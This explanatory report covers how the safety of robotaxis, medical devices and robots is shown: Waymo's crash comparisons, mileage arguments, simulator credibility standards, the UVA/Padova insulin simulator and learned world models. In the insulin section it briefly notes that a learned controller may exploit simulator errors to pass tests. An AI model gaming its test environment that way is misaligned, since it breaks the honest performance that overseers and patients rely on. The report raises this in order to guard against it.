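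Developers also build confidence in stages, using a clean record with a few cars to justify putting more on the road. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites an argument by Bishop and colleagues that this "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable, along with their method for limiting the risk as the fleet grows. There is good reason to start with few cars, because the first ones still expose the public to a risk that nobody has ruled out.

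Testers can also reduce the miles they need by counting less severe events. In 2013, Americans suffered about 70 road injuries for every death, so the zero-failure rule requires only about 4 million miles for injuries. Inferring the death rate from the injury rate is the weak point, because it assumes that the ratio between them is similar for machines and people. Many deaths with human drivers involve speeding, alcohol or unbelted passengers, and a robotaxi can avoid most of these. But a fault like the one in Tempe, where the software kept losing track of a woman crossing the road, could kill someone without first causing a series of minor crashes. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes another method, in which testers deliberately search for failure-prone conditions and then correct the statistics.

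### When old miles stop counting

All these calculations assume that λ stays the same. A software update can fix ten faults and introduce a new one, and the earlier miles provide no direct evidence about the new fault. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore note that software changes can require new evidence.

Even a large fleet gathers that evidence slowly. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver in four metropolitan areas by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). They drove about 92 million more there in the next six months, or 15 million a month. If one software release drove for a month without a serious-injury crash, the zero-failure rule would put its rate below 0.2 per million miles, barely under the human figure of 0.21. A month of driving could provide almost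 no evidence about the rate of deaths.

Discarding every earlier mile would be too strict when an update changes little. A developer can count the old miles as prior evidence and concentrate new tests on what changed, although those changes are hard to identify in a retrained neural network. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes the assumption that nothing changes as "normally wrong" but still useful as a check, because a claim that the evidence cannot support even when every past mile counts in full is certainly too strong.

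Moving to a new city raises the same problem, even if the software stays the same. Situations that are rare in one city may be common in another, and the controller may not have learned to handle them well. The National Academies compare this to a medical imaging system that is trained on a university hospital's patients and then makes more errors with military veterans or rural patients. Streets also contain things that were not in any training set, such as new kinds of vehicle. None of the cities in Waymo's published comparison gets much snow, so the results are of little use for predicting how safe the cars would be during a Minneapolis winter.

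### Waymo's first 271 million driverless miles

Waymo's data run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that the US road safety regulator requires. For the human benchmark, it uses police reports and mileage estimates from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to compensate. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

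Waymo also counts crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both human drivers and its own fleet. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing human crashes per mile with a fleet's crashed vehicles per mile would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
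| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Front-to-rear collision with injury | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |

Waymo shows its 95 per cent intervals only as error bars on graphs. The intervals in the table were calculated from the rounded counts using the exact Poisson method. They cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the human benchmark, which is treated as certain. Only large errors there would overturn the result. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction is still 74 per cent.

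The figures for single cities are much less certain. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of recording no such crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, ran its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The estimated reduction is based on 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles and has an uncertainty interval of roughly 60 to 76 per cent. Waymo's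 cars also had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses cover different crashes and years, but the gap is wide enough to justify examining how each one built its benchmark.

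IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it relied on the mileage that Waymo chose to publish, and its researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They kept only 22 per cent of the 736 public-road crashes in which any company's automation was engaged. They also criticized the federal reporting system, which does not require companies to disclose mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily and the others do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types across all driverless operators. This can show that a fleet has unusually few crashes at intersections for its total, but not how often the fleet crashes overall, because doubling its crashes in every category would leave the mix unchanged.

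Another criticism is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer for injuries overall, but it does not show exactly how much the empty seats contribute to the drop.

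The average human driver also has an older car. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles compared Waymo with recent human-driven models that have modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims. These reductions are only slightly smaller than those against all drivers, so newer equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage.

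On the streets where it operates, Waymo's service has far fewer injury and airbag crashes than the average human driver. This result covers the whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars in confusing situations, and combines data from many software releases. The data do not yet show how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways or with a consistently attentive driver. Seven pedestrian crashes are also too few to show whether children or people out at night face a higher risk than other pedestrians.

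The evidence on deaths is also inconclusive. Waymo does not report them separately and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so the published figures imply at most about three fatal crashes. Even if there were none, the zero-failure rule would only put the fatality rate below 1.10 per 100 million miles, which narrowly fails to show parity with the national average of 1.09 used by Kalra and Paddock. That average also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor match for city streets.

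Waymo's most direct evidence about deaths so far comes from simulation. The company reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. How much this adds to the road data depends on the simulator's accuracy.

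## Showing that a simulator is accurate enough for its purpose

Every simulator differs from reality somewhere, so an assessor needs to find out whether the differences could change the decision that the simulation supports. This process is called credibility assessment. When Waymo puts its software into reconstructed fatal crashes, the colour of the parked cars probably doesn't matter, but an error of a tenth of a second in the braking response could turn a collision into a near miss.

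Medical-device engineers have a detailed published procedure for showing that a simulator is accurate enough for its purpose. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued its verification and validation standard, ASME V&V 40, in 2018. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended it with nonbinding recommendations in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023). Vehicle law has its own credibility requirements.

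The FDA's guidance covers simulators built from equations for known physics or physiology, but not data-driven ones, including those built with machine learning. A developer can apply it to an equation-based model of the human body used to test a learned insulin controller, but the controller needs separate evidence. Some simulators mix equations with learned parts. In a webinar, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), FDA staff advised developers to separate the two as far as possible and apply the guidance only to the equations.

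### The question, the stakes and the goals

The assessment starts with a question about the real world. *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) uses the example of an implant that could crack under repeated loading. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. A usable question is whether the implant resists this cracking under the worst radial loads the developer expects.

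The developer then states the context of use, which is what the model and other evidence will each contribute to the answer. For the implant, engineers combine computed stresses with laboratory fatigue tests to estimate a safety margin. One model can need a separate assessment for each use. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, a case study in applying ASME V&V 40, describes two uses for a single bone-plate model. One is to check whether a design change, such as a different number of holes, weakens an existing plate, and the other is to predict the strength of plates with new shapes. Many of the model's errors may cancel out when it compares two similar plates, but they will not when it predicts the strength of a new one.

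The next step is to assess model risk, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. Model risk has two parts, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence. It is low if animal tests address the same question and high if the simulation is the only source of evidence. Decision consequence is the severity and probability of the harm that a wrong decision would cause.

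Model risk depends on how much the simulation influences a decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. An excellent simulator and a poor one therefore carry the same model risk if developers use them for the same decision, and that risk determines how much evidence each one needs. Suppose a car maker uses a simulation to find out whether its automatic braking protects pedestrians. The consequences are serious however it uses the simulation, because a wrong answer could kill someone. The simulation's influence is modest if the car maker then repeats every important case on a track, but high if it simulates the braking in order to skip the track tests.

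The developer uses the model risk to set credibility goals. ASME V&V 40 lists 23 credibility factors, each with example levels of rigour. For example, the levels for the number of physical samples in a comparison are one, several, and enough for statistical analysis. A high-risk use would normally call for the highest level. Before doing the work, the developer also explains why the planned evidence would be enough, and can ask the FDA to comment on the plan. This makes it harder to measure an error first and then declare it tolerable.

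The result is still a judgement, because the FDA does not specify how much credibility each type of submission needs, and its staff acknowledged in the webinar that V&V 40 gives no formula for a final score. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about the same file, but they could at least see which piece of evidence they disagreed about.

### Checking the code

In simulation, verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, which requires no physical data. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) divides verification into two tasks.

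Code verification looks for programming errors by running problems with known exact answers. The most stringent test measures how fast the error shrinks as the calculation becomes finer. Most simulators advance in small steps of length *h*, and for small steps the error is roughly

*E*(*h*) ≈ *C* × *h*^*p*,

where *C* is a constant and *p* depends on the numerical method. If *p* should be 2, halving the step should cut the error to a quarter. An engineer who finds that it only halves has probably found a bug, even if the output looks plausible.

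Calculation verification estimates the numerical error in the real application, where nobody knows the exact answer. Engineers reduce the step size until the result almost stops changing. Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, warn against doing this for only one "representative" patient. A step size that keeps the error below 1 per cent for that patient may produce a much larger error for another. They suggest checking random samples of virtual patients, or the patients likely to be hardest to compute. Similarly, in a driving simulator, a step size that works for steady cruising may be too coarse for a skid.

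### Comparing the model with physical data

A simulator can solve its equations correctly and still be inaccurate because the equations are wrong. Validation checks for this by comparing the simulator's output with physical measurements, which must be independent of the data used to build it. For example, engineers might calibrate a tyre model by adjusting it until it reproduces 20 measured stops. Those stops show that the model can fit the data, but the engineers need data from further stops to test whether it can predict.

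The measurements can come from a laboratory bench, from individual animals or patients, or from a whole population. The FDA lists these among eight categories of credibility evidence and does not rank them. A bench test allows precise control, but its conditions may be very different from those of actual use. For example, engineers can measure strain in a synthetic bone under a known load, but patients differ in anatomy, bone tissue and the way they walk.

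Agreement also means little without an estimate of uncertainty. Viceconti and colleagues name three sources of uncertainty in a model: its assumptions, its numerical solution and its inputs. The physical measurements add their own. To see how inputs matter, consider a car braking from 50 km/h on a wet road. Once the brakes are fully on, its stopping distance is

*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*),

where *v* is the speed, *μ* the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With *μ* = 0.5, the car stops in about 20 metres. But if all the engineers know is that *μ* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the distance could be anything from 16 to 25 metres. For a pedestrian 22 metres away, the honest result is neither a pass nor a fail. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend treating such a verdict as unresolved and using it to decide what to measure next.

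Running the simulator more often averages out random variation between runs, but it does not remove this kind of uncertainty. A million runs with the same wrong friction value give a precise but wrong answer. Adding detail to the model may not help either. Viceconti and colleagues point out that complex models usually need more parameters, some of them poorly known, and that their basic errors are harder to find.

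The last check is applicability, or how close the validation conditions were to the intended use. A braking model validated at 50 km/h on dry asphalt gives some support to a claim about 60 km/h on the same surface, but very little to a claim about ice. The developer should state these limits in the final report. For example, *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep*, a 2024 study of a wear model, concludes that the model is credible for low-to-medium-risk applications, and only in one mode of testing.

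### Measuring false confidence and false alarms

For a pass-or-fail test, the most direct way to measure the sim-to-real gap is to run the same situations in the simulator and on the machine and count how often the outcomes differ. The table shows invented data for 1,000 paired trials of a braking system.

| | Real car passes | Real car fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated car passes** | 940 | 10 (false confidence) |
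| **Simulated car fails** | 30 (false alarms) | 20 |

The verdicts agreed in 96 per cent of trials, but the simulator missed 10 of the 30 real failures, and 30 of the 50 failures it reported were false alarms. A simulator that passed every car would detect no failures, yet it would agree with reality in 97 per cent of trials. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks that report the full table and separate routine situations from those close to the pass mark.

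A developer can reduce false confidence by making the simulated test stricter, for example by requiring the car to stop with two metres to spare. This will also cause more false alarms, in which a car fails in simulation but would have passed in reality. A stricter test is often worthwhile when a missed failure could kill someone, but an assessor needs the rates of both false confidence and false alarms to judge whether it is. Some disagreements between simulated and physical results may also be due to chance, because two physical runs of the same situation can differ.

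Many studies measure something easier than verdicts, such as how closely simulated images resemble real ones. These measurements are useful only if the differences they detect change the car's behaviour in a way that affects the verdict. More realistic images may not change the car's behaviour at all. A timing error of 0.1 seconds shifts a car travelling at 50 km/h by 1.4 metres, which doesn't matter on an empty road but changes the verdict if the car would otherwise have stopped one metre short of a pedestrian.

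### Why a simulator can suit braking but not cameras

Braking depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure, including speed, mass, tyre friction and the delay before the brakes engage. Engineers can perform 50 stops on a track and compare the stopping distances with the simulator's predictions. If the distances match closely, the simulator is credible for braking on similar surfaces. But those stops don't test whether a camera would recognize a person in a dark raincoat.

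A simulator used to test perception software has to reproduce what reaches that software, such as glare, lens dirt, sensor noise and reflections from wet asphalt. It is also hard to tell which details matter. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that synthetic and real images can look alike to people but produce different internal representations and downstream responses in a neural network. Engineers therefore have to run the perception software on matching real and simulated scenes and compare what it detects, rather than approve the images by eye.

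Some simulators avoid the problem by giving the driving software the exact position of every object. Volvo's reruns of the Tempe crash, for example, assumed perfect sensors. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, also permits simulations with perfect perception in its virtual tests, alongside physical checks. Supplying exact positions is a reasonable way to test the braking alone.

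Recorded street footage can test detection, but only in an open loop, where the car's actions don't change what it sees next. A claim that the whole car avoids pedestrians needs evidence about detection, braking, and how they affect each other.

### What 235 driving studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues' October 2026 mapping shows how researchers have approached the sim-to-real gap in driving tests. On 4 May 2026 they searched the academic database Scopus for English-language publications from 2018 onwards and found 4,195 records. They removed 1,009 whose peer review they could not verify, screened the remaining 3,186 and kept 235 studies that measured the gap or tried to reduce it.

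Of these studies, 179 (76 per cent) worked on ways to reduce the gap. The most common approach combined simulation with real equipment, and others generated more realistic images or calibrated the behaviour of simulated traffic. Another 56 studies measured the gap without trying to reduce it. Almost all the studies reported some evaluation, but 15 of those that worked only on reducing the gap did not substantively test whether their method worked.

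The mapping groups the main measurements into four families.

| What the study measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception, such as detection accuracy | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration or steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Sixty-one studies used measurements from at least two of the four families, nine from at least three, and three from all four. Only about one study in seven measured a safety outcome, the type of result closest to a safety verdict.

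The 76 per cent figure reflects what researchers set out to do, not how often they succeeded or how much of the gap they closed. A method that halves an error may still leave too much of it. Some of the 61 studies may have reported, for example, both image quality and crash rates without testing whether one affects the other, and Lambertenghi and colleagues' data do not show how many tested for such a link. The other 174 studies are not necessarily deficient, because someone who wants to know how rain affects a laser scanner may need only sensor measurements.

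The sample leaves out industrial reports and probably under-represents failed methods, so it provides little evidence of what car makers do internally. The three reviewers split most of the screening and measured their agreement on only ten pilot studies. Outsiders would struggle to check much of the underlying work because 80 per cent of the studies reported no public code, data or other materials.

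Assessors can best use the mapping as a guide to missing evidence. Plenty of research covers how to make simulators more realistic, but much less covers how often the remaining errors change a verdict.

### Why good components can make an unreliable simulator

A driving simulator usually combines separate models of the sensors, traffic, brakes and tyres, often from different suppliers. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) reviewed methods for judging the combined simulator from the credibility of its parts and found none adequate.

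Small errors in a simulator can add up. Suppose a simulated car travelling at 50 km/h stops three metres short of a pedestrian. The perception model detects her 0.15 seconds earlier than the real camera would, which shortens the simulated stopping distance by 2.1 metres. The brake model reaches full force 0.1 seconds too soon, which takes off another 1.4 metres. The tyre model has 5 per cent too much grip, which takes off about 0.7 metres on a dry road. Any one of these errors would still leave the real car short of the pedestrian, but together they come to 4.2 metres, so the real car would hit her.

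The components also affect one another. Hard braking tips the front of a car down, which changes the camera's view. If engineers validated the camera model only on a level car, they have not shown that it is accurate during hard braking. A simulator runs many of these interactions in a loop, so an error in one component can change the inputs to all the others.

Testing only the complete simulator can miss errors that cancel each other out. A simulated car with too much tyre grip and brakes that respond too slowly might have the correct stopping distance on dry asphalt but a badly wrong one on ice. Pathmanathan and colleagues call this getting the "right answer for the wrong reason". They recommend validating the components as well as the whole, and deciding where to concentrate that work by using sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to find which ones most affect the result.

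Showing that a simulator is accurate enough is harder when suppliers deliver their models as compiled files to protect trade secrets. The buyer can run such a model but cannot inspect it, and has to rely largely on the supplier's account of its credibility. Barbedienne and colleagues suggest replacing one component at a time with a cruder version. The component probably matters little in the situation under test if the final result barely changes, and deserves closer checking if the result changes a lot. The idea is promising but is not yet an established method.

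### The insulin simulator

The best-known case of a regulator accepting simulation in place of physical tests concerns type 1 diabetes. People with this disease produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A closed-loop insulin system, or artificial pancreas, measures glucose with a sensor, calculates a dose and delivers it through a pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can cause unconsciousness or death.

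In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova, known as UVA/Padova, as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin algorithms. According to *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014), this was the first time a computer model had replaced preclinical trials of such treatments. In the terms of ASME V&V 40, published ten years after the decision, the question was whether an algorithm was ready to try on people, and the simulator had a large influence on the answer. It had much less influence on whether the finished product could go on sale, because human trials still had to come first.

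The simulator represents the body as a set of connected compartments. Carbohydrate passes from the stomach through the gut into the blood, and insulin enters the blood from under the skin. Insulin makes tissues absorb more glucose and the liver release less. The 2008 version used 13 differential equations with 26 free parameters. Further models added the errors of a glucose sensor and the discrete doses of a pump, so a developer could connect an algorithm and simulate the whole control loop.

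Each of the 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) is one set of parameter values. The developers drew these values from statistical distributions, but at the time they had reliable distributions only for adults without diabetes. To create adults with diabetes, they kept the variation between people and shifted some averages, for example by raising the liver's glucose production. The distributions for the younger groups were adjusted twice, because the developers then shifted the averages again to make children more sensitive to insulin and adolescents less sensitive.

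### Missing hypoglycaemia and the 2013 revision

*The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that hypoglycaemia was much more frequent when researchers tested closed-loop systems on people than it had been in the virtual patients. The simulator had underestimated one of the most dangerous effects of the treatment, so an algorithm that gave slightly too much insulin could look safe in simulation and then cause low glucose in a patient.

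Part of the problem was how the model treated insulin at low glucose levels. In the 2008 version, the rate at which insulin-sensitive tissue absorbed glucose was

*U* = (*V*₀ + *V*₁*X*) × *G* / (*K* + *G*),

where *G* is the glucose in the tissue, *X* is the action of insulin, and *V*₀, *V*₁ and *K* are parameters of the virtual patient. Experiments had shown that insulin's effect paradoxically becomes stronger when blood glucose falls below a certain level. The 2013 version therefore used

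*U* = (*V*₀ + *V*₁*X*(1 + *r* × risk)) × *G* / (*K* + *G*).

Here *r* is another parameter, and "risk" is zero while blood glucose is at or above the patient's baseline. The risk grows as glucose falls towards 60 mg/dl and stays constant below that. Once glucose falls below the baseline, the same amount of insulin now lowers it faster.

The developers checked this change against data from 32 patients in whom researchers had deliberately lowered glucose to 50 mg/dl. They also added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose by making the liver release it, and reduced the average baseline from 140 to 120 mg/dl to match the target in recent trials. The model of injected glucagon was based on data from only 11 adults, and Dalla Man and colleagues acknowledge that it was hard to separate glucagon's effect from that of the constantly changing insulin.

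They also changed how they selected virtual patients. The 2008 method could produce physiologically implausible people, so the new one rejected candidates with unrealistic insulin needs and those beyond the 95th percentile on a statistical measure of distance from the average. This made the group more realistic, but Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that a test of safety limits should include the extremes of the population, even if a few of the virtual patients are unrealistic. A group can also be too small to include rare patients. If one adult in 100 has a metabolism that an algorithm can't handle, a random group of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such person.

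The developers then compared simulations of 100 virtual adults from the revised 2013 simulator with data from a clinical trial. In the trial, 24 patients each ate a dinner and a breakfast on two occasions, once with closed-loop control and once without, which gave 96 glucose profiles. The simulator reproduced the frequency of hypoglycaemia well, and its other outcome measures were similar to the patients'.

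The comparison is good evidence that the revision fixed the known fault, at least for adults after a meal. It is weaker evidence that no other faults remain, because the developers already knew which discrepancy they had to remove. The 96 profiles also came from only 24 people, and the comparison did not include the virtual children or adolescents.

The FDA had accepted simulation in place of animal trials but still required human trials, which exposed the error. If simulation had replaced the human trials too, the extra hypoglycaemia might first have appeared among ordinary users.

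### How developers use the simulator now

The FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions only for simulating a single meal. Users could simulate a whole day, but Dalla Man and colleagues warned that the results would be unrealistic because a virtual patient's parameters never changed. The same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, even though a real person's sensitivity to insulin varies over the day. A 2017 version added this variation, including the rise in glucose that many patients have around dawn, and extended the simulations to full days with several meals.

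Thirty-two academic research groups had used the 2008 version by the time its successor appeared. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a 2026 review, calls the simulator the gold standard for validating artificial-pancreas algorithms. The review also describes it as "validated only in silico", meaning by computer alone, but this description omits the 2014 comparison with patients. Researchers now also use the simulator to study glucose sensors and new types of insulin. For example, *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* added a model of a long-acting insulin so that the simulator could compare two such products.

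Researchers also use the simulator to evaluate insulin controllers that learn by trial and error, as in *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*. A controller trained on these virtual patients also needs testing on something else, because it may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

Exercise remains a gap in the evidence. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, a 2022 study of insulin dosing during aerobic activity, used a different simulator because UVA/Padova did not model the effect of physical activity on glucose. Passing every UVA/Padova test would therefore have provided no evidence of how a controller performs when a patient exercises.

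## Simulators that are themselves learned models

Engineers increasingly test robots and cars in world models, which are neural networks that have learned from recordings how a scene responds to actions. When the insulin simulator missed hypoglycaemia, its developers could change the equation responsible, but a world model has no such equation to change. The FDA's credibility guidance excludes simulators built with machine learning, so assessors need another way to judge them.

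### From recorded video to a closed-loop test

The training data are videos paired with a record of the machine's actions at each moment. The network receives the current image and the next few actions and predicts the frames that follow. Training adjusts it until its predictions resemble the recorded frames. In the notation of the control loop, it estimates *P*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ), the probability of each possible next observation given the current observation and action, without computing masses or forces.

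Developers often start from a general video generator. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings, using the robot's commanded positions as the actions. The robot has two arms and four cameras, and the model generates all four views together so that they agree.

To run a test, an engineer supplies a starting image and an instruction, such as putting a banana in a bowl. The controller returns about a second of movements, the world model generates the frames those movements should produce, and the controller uses the new frames to choose its next movements. A person or another AI model watches the video and decides whether the task succeeded. Errors can accumulate because each frame builds on earlier generated ones. The Veo tests lasted only eight seconds each.

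### Physics engines and reconstructed scenes

A physics engine computes motion from explicit quantities such as friction, which an engineer can check against measurements. But someone has to model every object, and cloth and liquids are hard to simulate. Matching the simulated images to a real camera can take months, according to DeepMind. With a learned world model, the engineer can add a pair of scissors to the scene by editing the first image.

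Engineers can also reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from a single recorded drive, but they can check the result against the recording only near the original route. Waymo (2026) explains that such scenes break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from that route, because the cameras never recorded what the new view should contain. Replayed traffic also doesn't react to the tested car, so if that car brakes earlier than the original did, the recorded car behind will drive into it. *CausalDrive* (2026) calls these false alarms "ghost" collisions and reports significantly fewer of them when a world model generates traffic that reacts.

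A world model can show places and reactions that no camera recorded, so there is no recording to check them against.

### Actions that nobody recorded

Suppose a network is trained on 10,000 clips of cars approaching a stationary queue. In 9,990 of them the driver brakes in time, and in the other ten the driver brakes late and swerves onto the hard shoulder. An engineer then uses the network to test a controller that fails to detect the queue and holds its speed. No clip shows what happens in that case, but the network still has to generate the next frame. It may generate a crash, but because every training clip ended with the car undamaged, it may instead generate a queue that moves off just in time. The controller would then pass the test even though it would crash on a real road.

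A world model's predictions are supported by data only where the tested controller acts much as the recorded drivers or robots did. Elsewhere they are extrapolation. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, call this the action-coverage gap. Another million clips of careful driving would do little to narrow this gap. It is widest for bad controllers, which the test most needs to catch, because they depart furthest from what careful drivers do.

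*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) uses real crashes to demonstrate the problem. For each of 100 dashcam scenes in which the filming car was in a collision, the study gave world models an image from between 0.5 and 2 seconds before impact and the path the car actually took. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, often generated a future without a collision. A single image does not show how fast other vehicles are moving, so some of these misses may have been unavoidable. But a new model, trained on about 6,200 crash clips as well as routine driving, anticipated imminent collisions more faithfully from the same inputs and generated relatively few false ones. Its training also put extra weight on the parts of the image that contained other road users, so the crash clips may not account for all of the improvement.

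Robot recordings have a similar bias because developers mostly collect successful demonstrations. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a world model generated a clean lift of a milk carton where the recorded attempt had failed. In *ProWorld* (2026), a line fitted through the results gave a controller that never succeeds an estimated success rate of about 18 per cent. Adding failures to the training data lowered this to about 11 per cent. The bias also makes weak controllers look closer to strong ones. *GroundedDream* (2026), which used a conventional simulator as its reference, found that two world models overestimated weak controllers the most.

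### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels for deciding when a world model's results should count as safety evidence. A model must satisfy each level before it can qualify for the next.

| Level | What the model's user may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | Only that the video looks plausible | Measurements of visual quality and stability over time |
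| L1: action-robust | Different actions produce correspondingly different results | Tests of whether the generated motion follows the commands |
| L2: envelope-declared | Verdicts are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of run | A description of the conditions that the training data cover, checks against real behaviour there, a limit on accumulated error, and a detector that refuses unfamiliar inputs |
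| L3: failure-attributable | Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the controller caused a failure | Recognizable signs of simulator failure and a method for assigning the cause, calibrated on real failures |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the stated conditions, good results in simulation predict good results in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and physical outcomes |

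L2 is like declaring an operating domain, except that the designers cannot choose the boundary. The training data determine where a world model is reliable, and nobody can determine those limits from a specification.

The ladder is a proposal and has not been adopted as a standard. Oefinger and colleagues derived it partly by analogy with the rules for conventional simulators, and they have not yet shown that the levels are in the right order or that together they are sufficient. They acknowledge that general methods for L2 do not yet exist and that the failure data for L3 are scarce.

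L4 may be too lenient for safety work, because a simulator that always predicted half the real failure rate would still correlate perfectly with reality. An assessor would still want paired trials that show how often a system that passes in simulation fails in the physical world.

### Vista and Epona

To try out the lower levels, Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving world models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They used 400 clips split evenly among eight manoeuvres such as curving left or stopping. Each model received a path to follow and generated a video. A separate network then estimated from the video which manoeuvre the car had made and where it had gone.

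| Measurement | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same, with more weight on motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest run with an average error within half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

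Vista's videos looked more like real footage, but Epona followed commands better on every measure, so choosing the better-looking model would have meant choosing the worse one for testing. Both models beat the 12.5 per cent expected by chance for the manoeuvre, so both reached L1. Neither reached L2, because the study measured only how long each model kept to its commands, not whether its reactions matched real ones.

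The comparison has weaknesses. The Vista videos came from an earlier benchmark, while the team generated Epona's through an adapter. The network that judged the paths is off by 0.77 metres on average even with real video, though that error is too small to explain a difference of more than two metres. A single pair of models shows that video can look good without following commands well, but not how often this happens. *World-in-World* (Zhang, 2026) likewise found that good visual quality did not guarantee success at tasks and that controllability mattered more.

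Even Epona's results would be poor for a safety test, since it got nearly half the manoeuvres wrong. A car braking from 50 km/h on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5 takes 2.8 seconds to stop, which is longer than Vista's limit and close to Epona's. The commands were paths rather than brake pressures, so a model that showed a car stopping on ice in 15 metres would have scored well if the commanded path required it. A separate model therefore has to supply the vehicle's physics.

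### Comparisons with physical trials

The case for world models rests on studies that compare their predictions with results from real robots. *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested three robot controllers starting only from images of real scenes. It compared the results with physical trials from *OpenVLA* (2024), which covered 17 tasks with ten attempts at each. The predicted rates below come from Paper Notes' *WorldGym*, a summary of the study.

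| Controller | Success on the real robot | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

The predicted and real overall rates differ by only three or four percentage points, and their order is the same. The matching order of the bottom two is weak evidence, though, because their real rates are 1.5 points apart and each has a standard error of nearly three points. Task by task, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.78, where 1 would mean that they lay exactly on a rising straight line. According to Paper Notes, such an evaluation takes under an hour of computing, compared with days of work with a robot.

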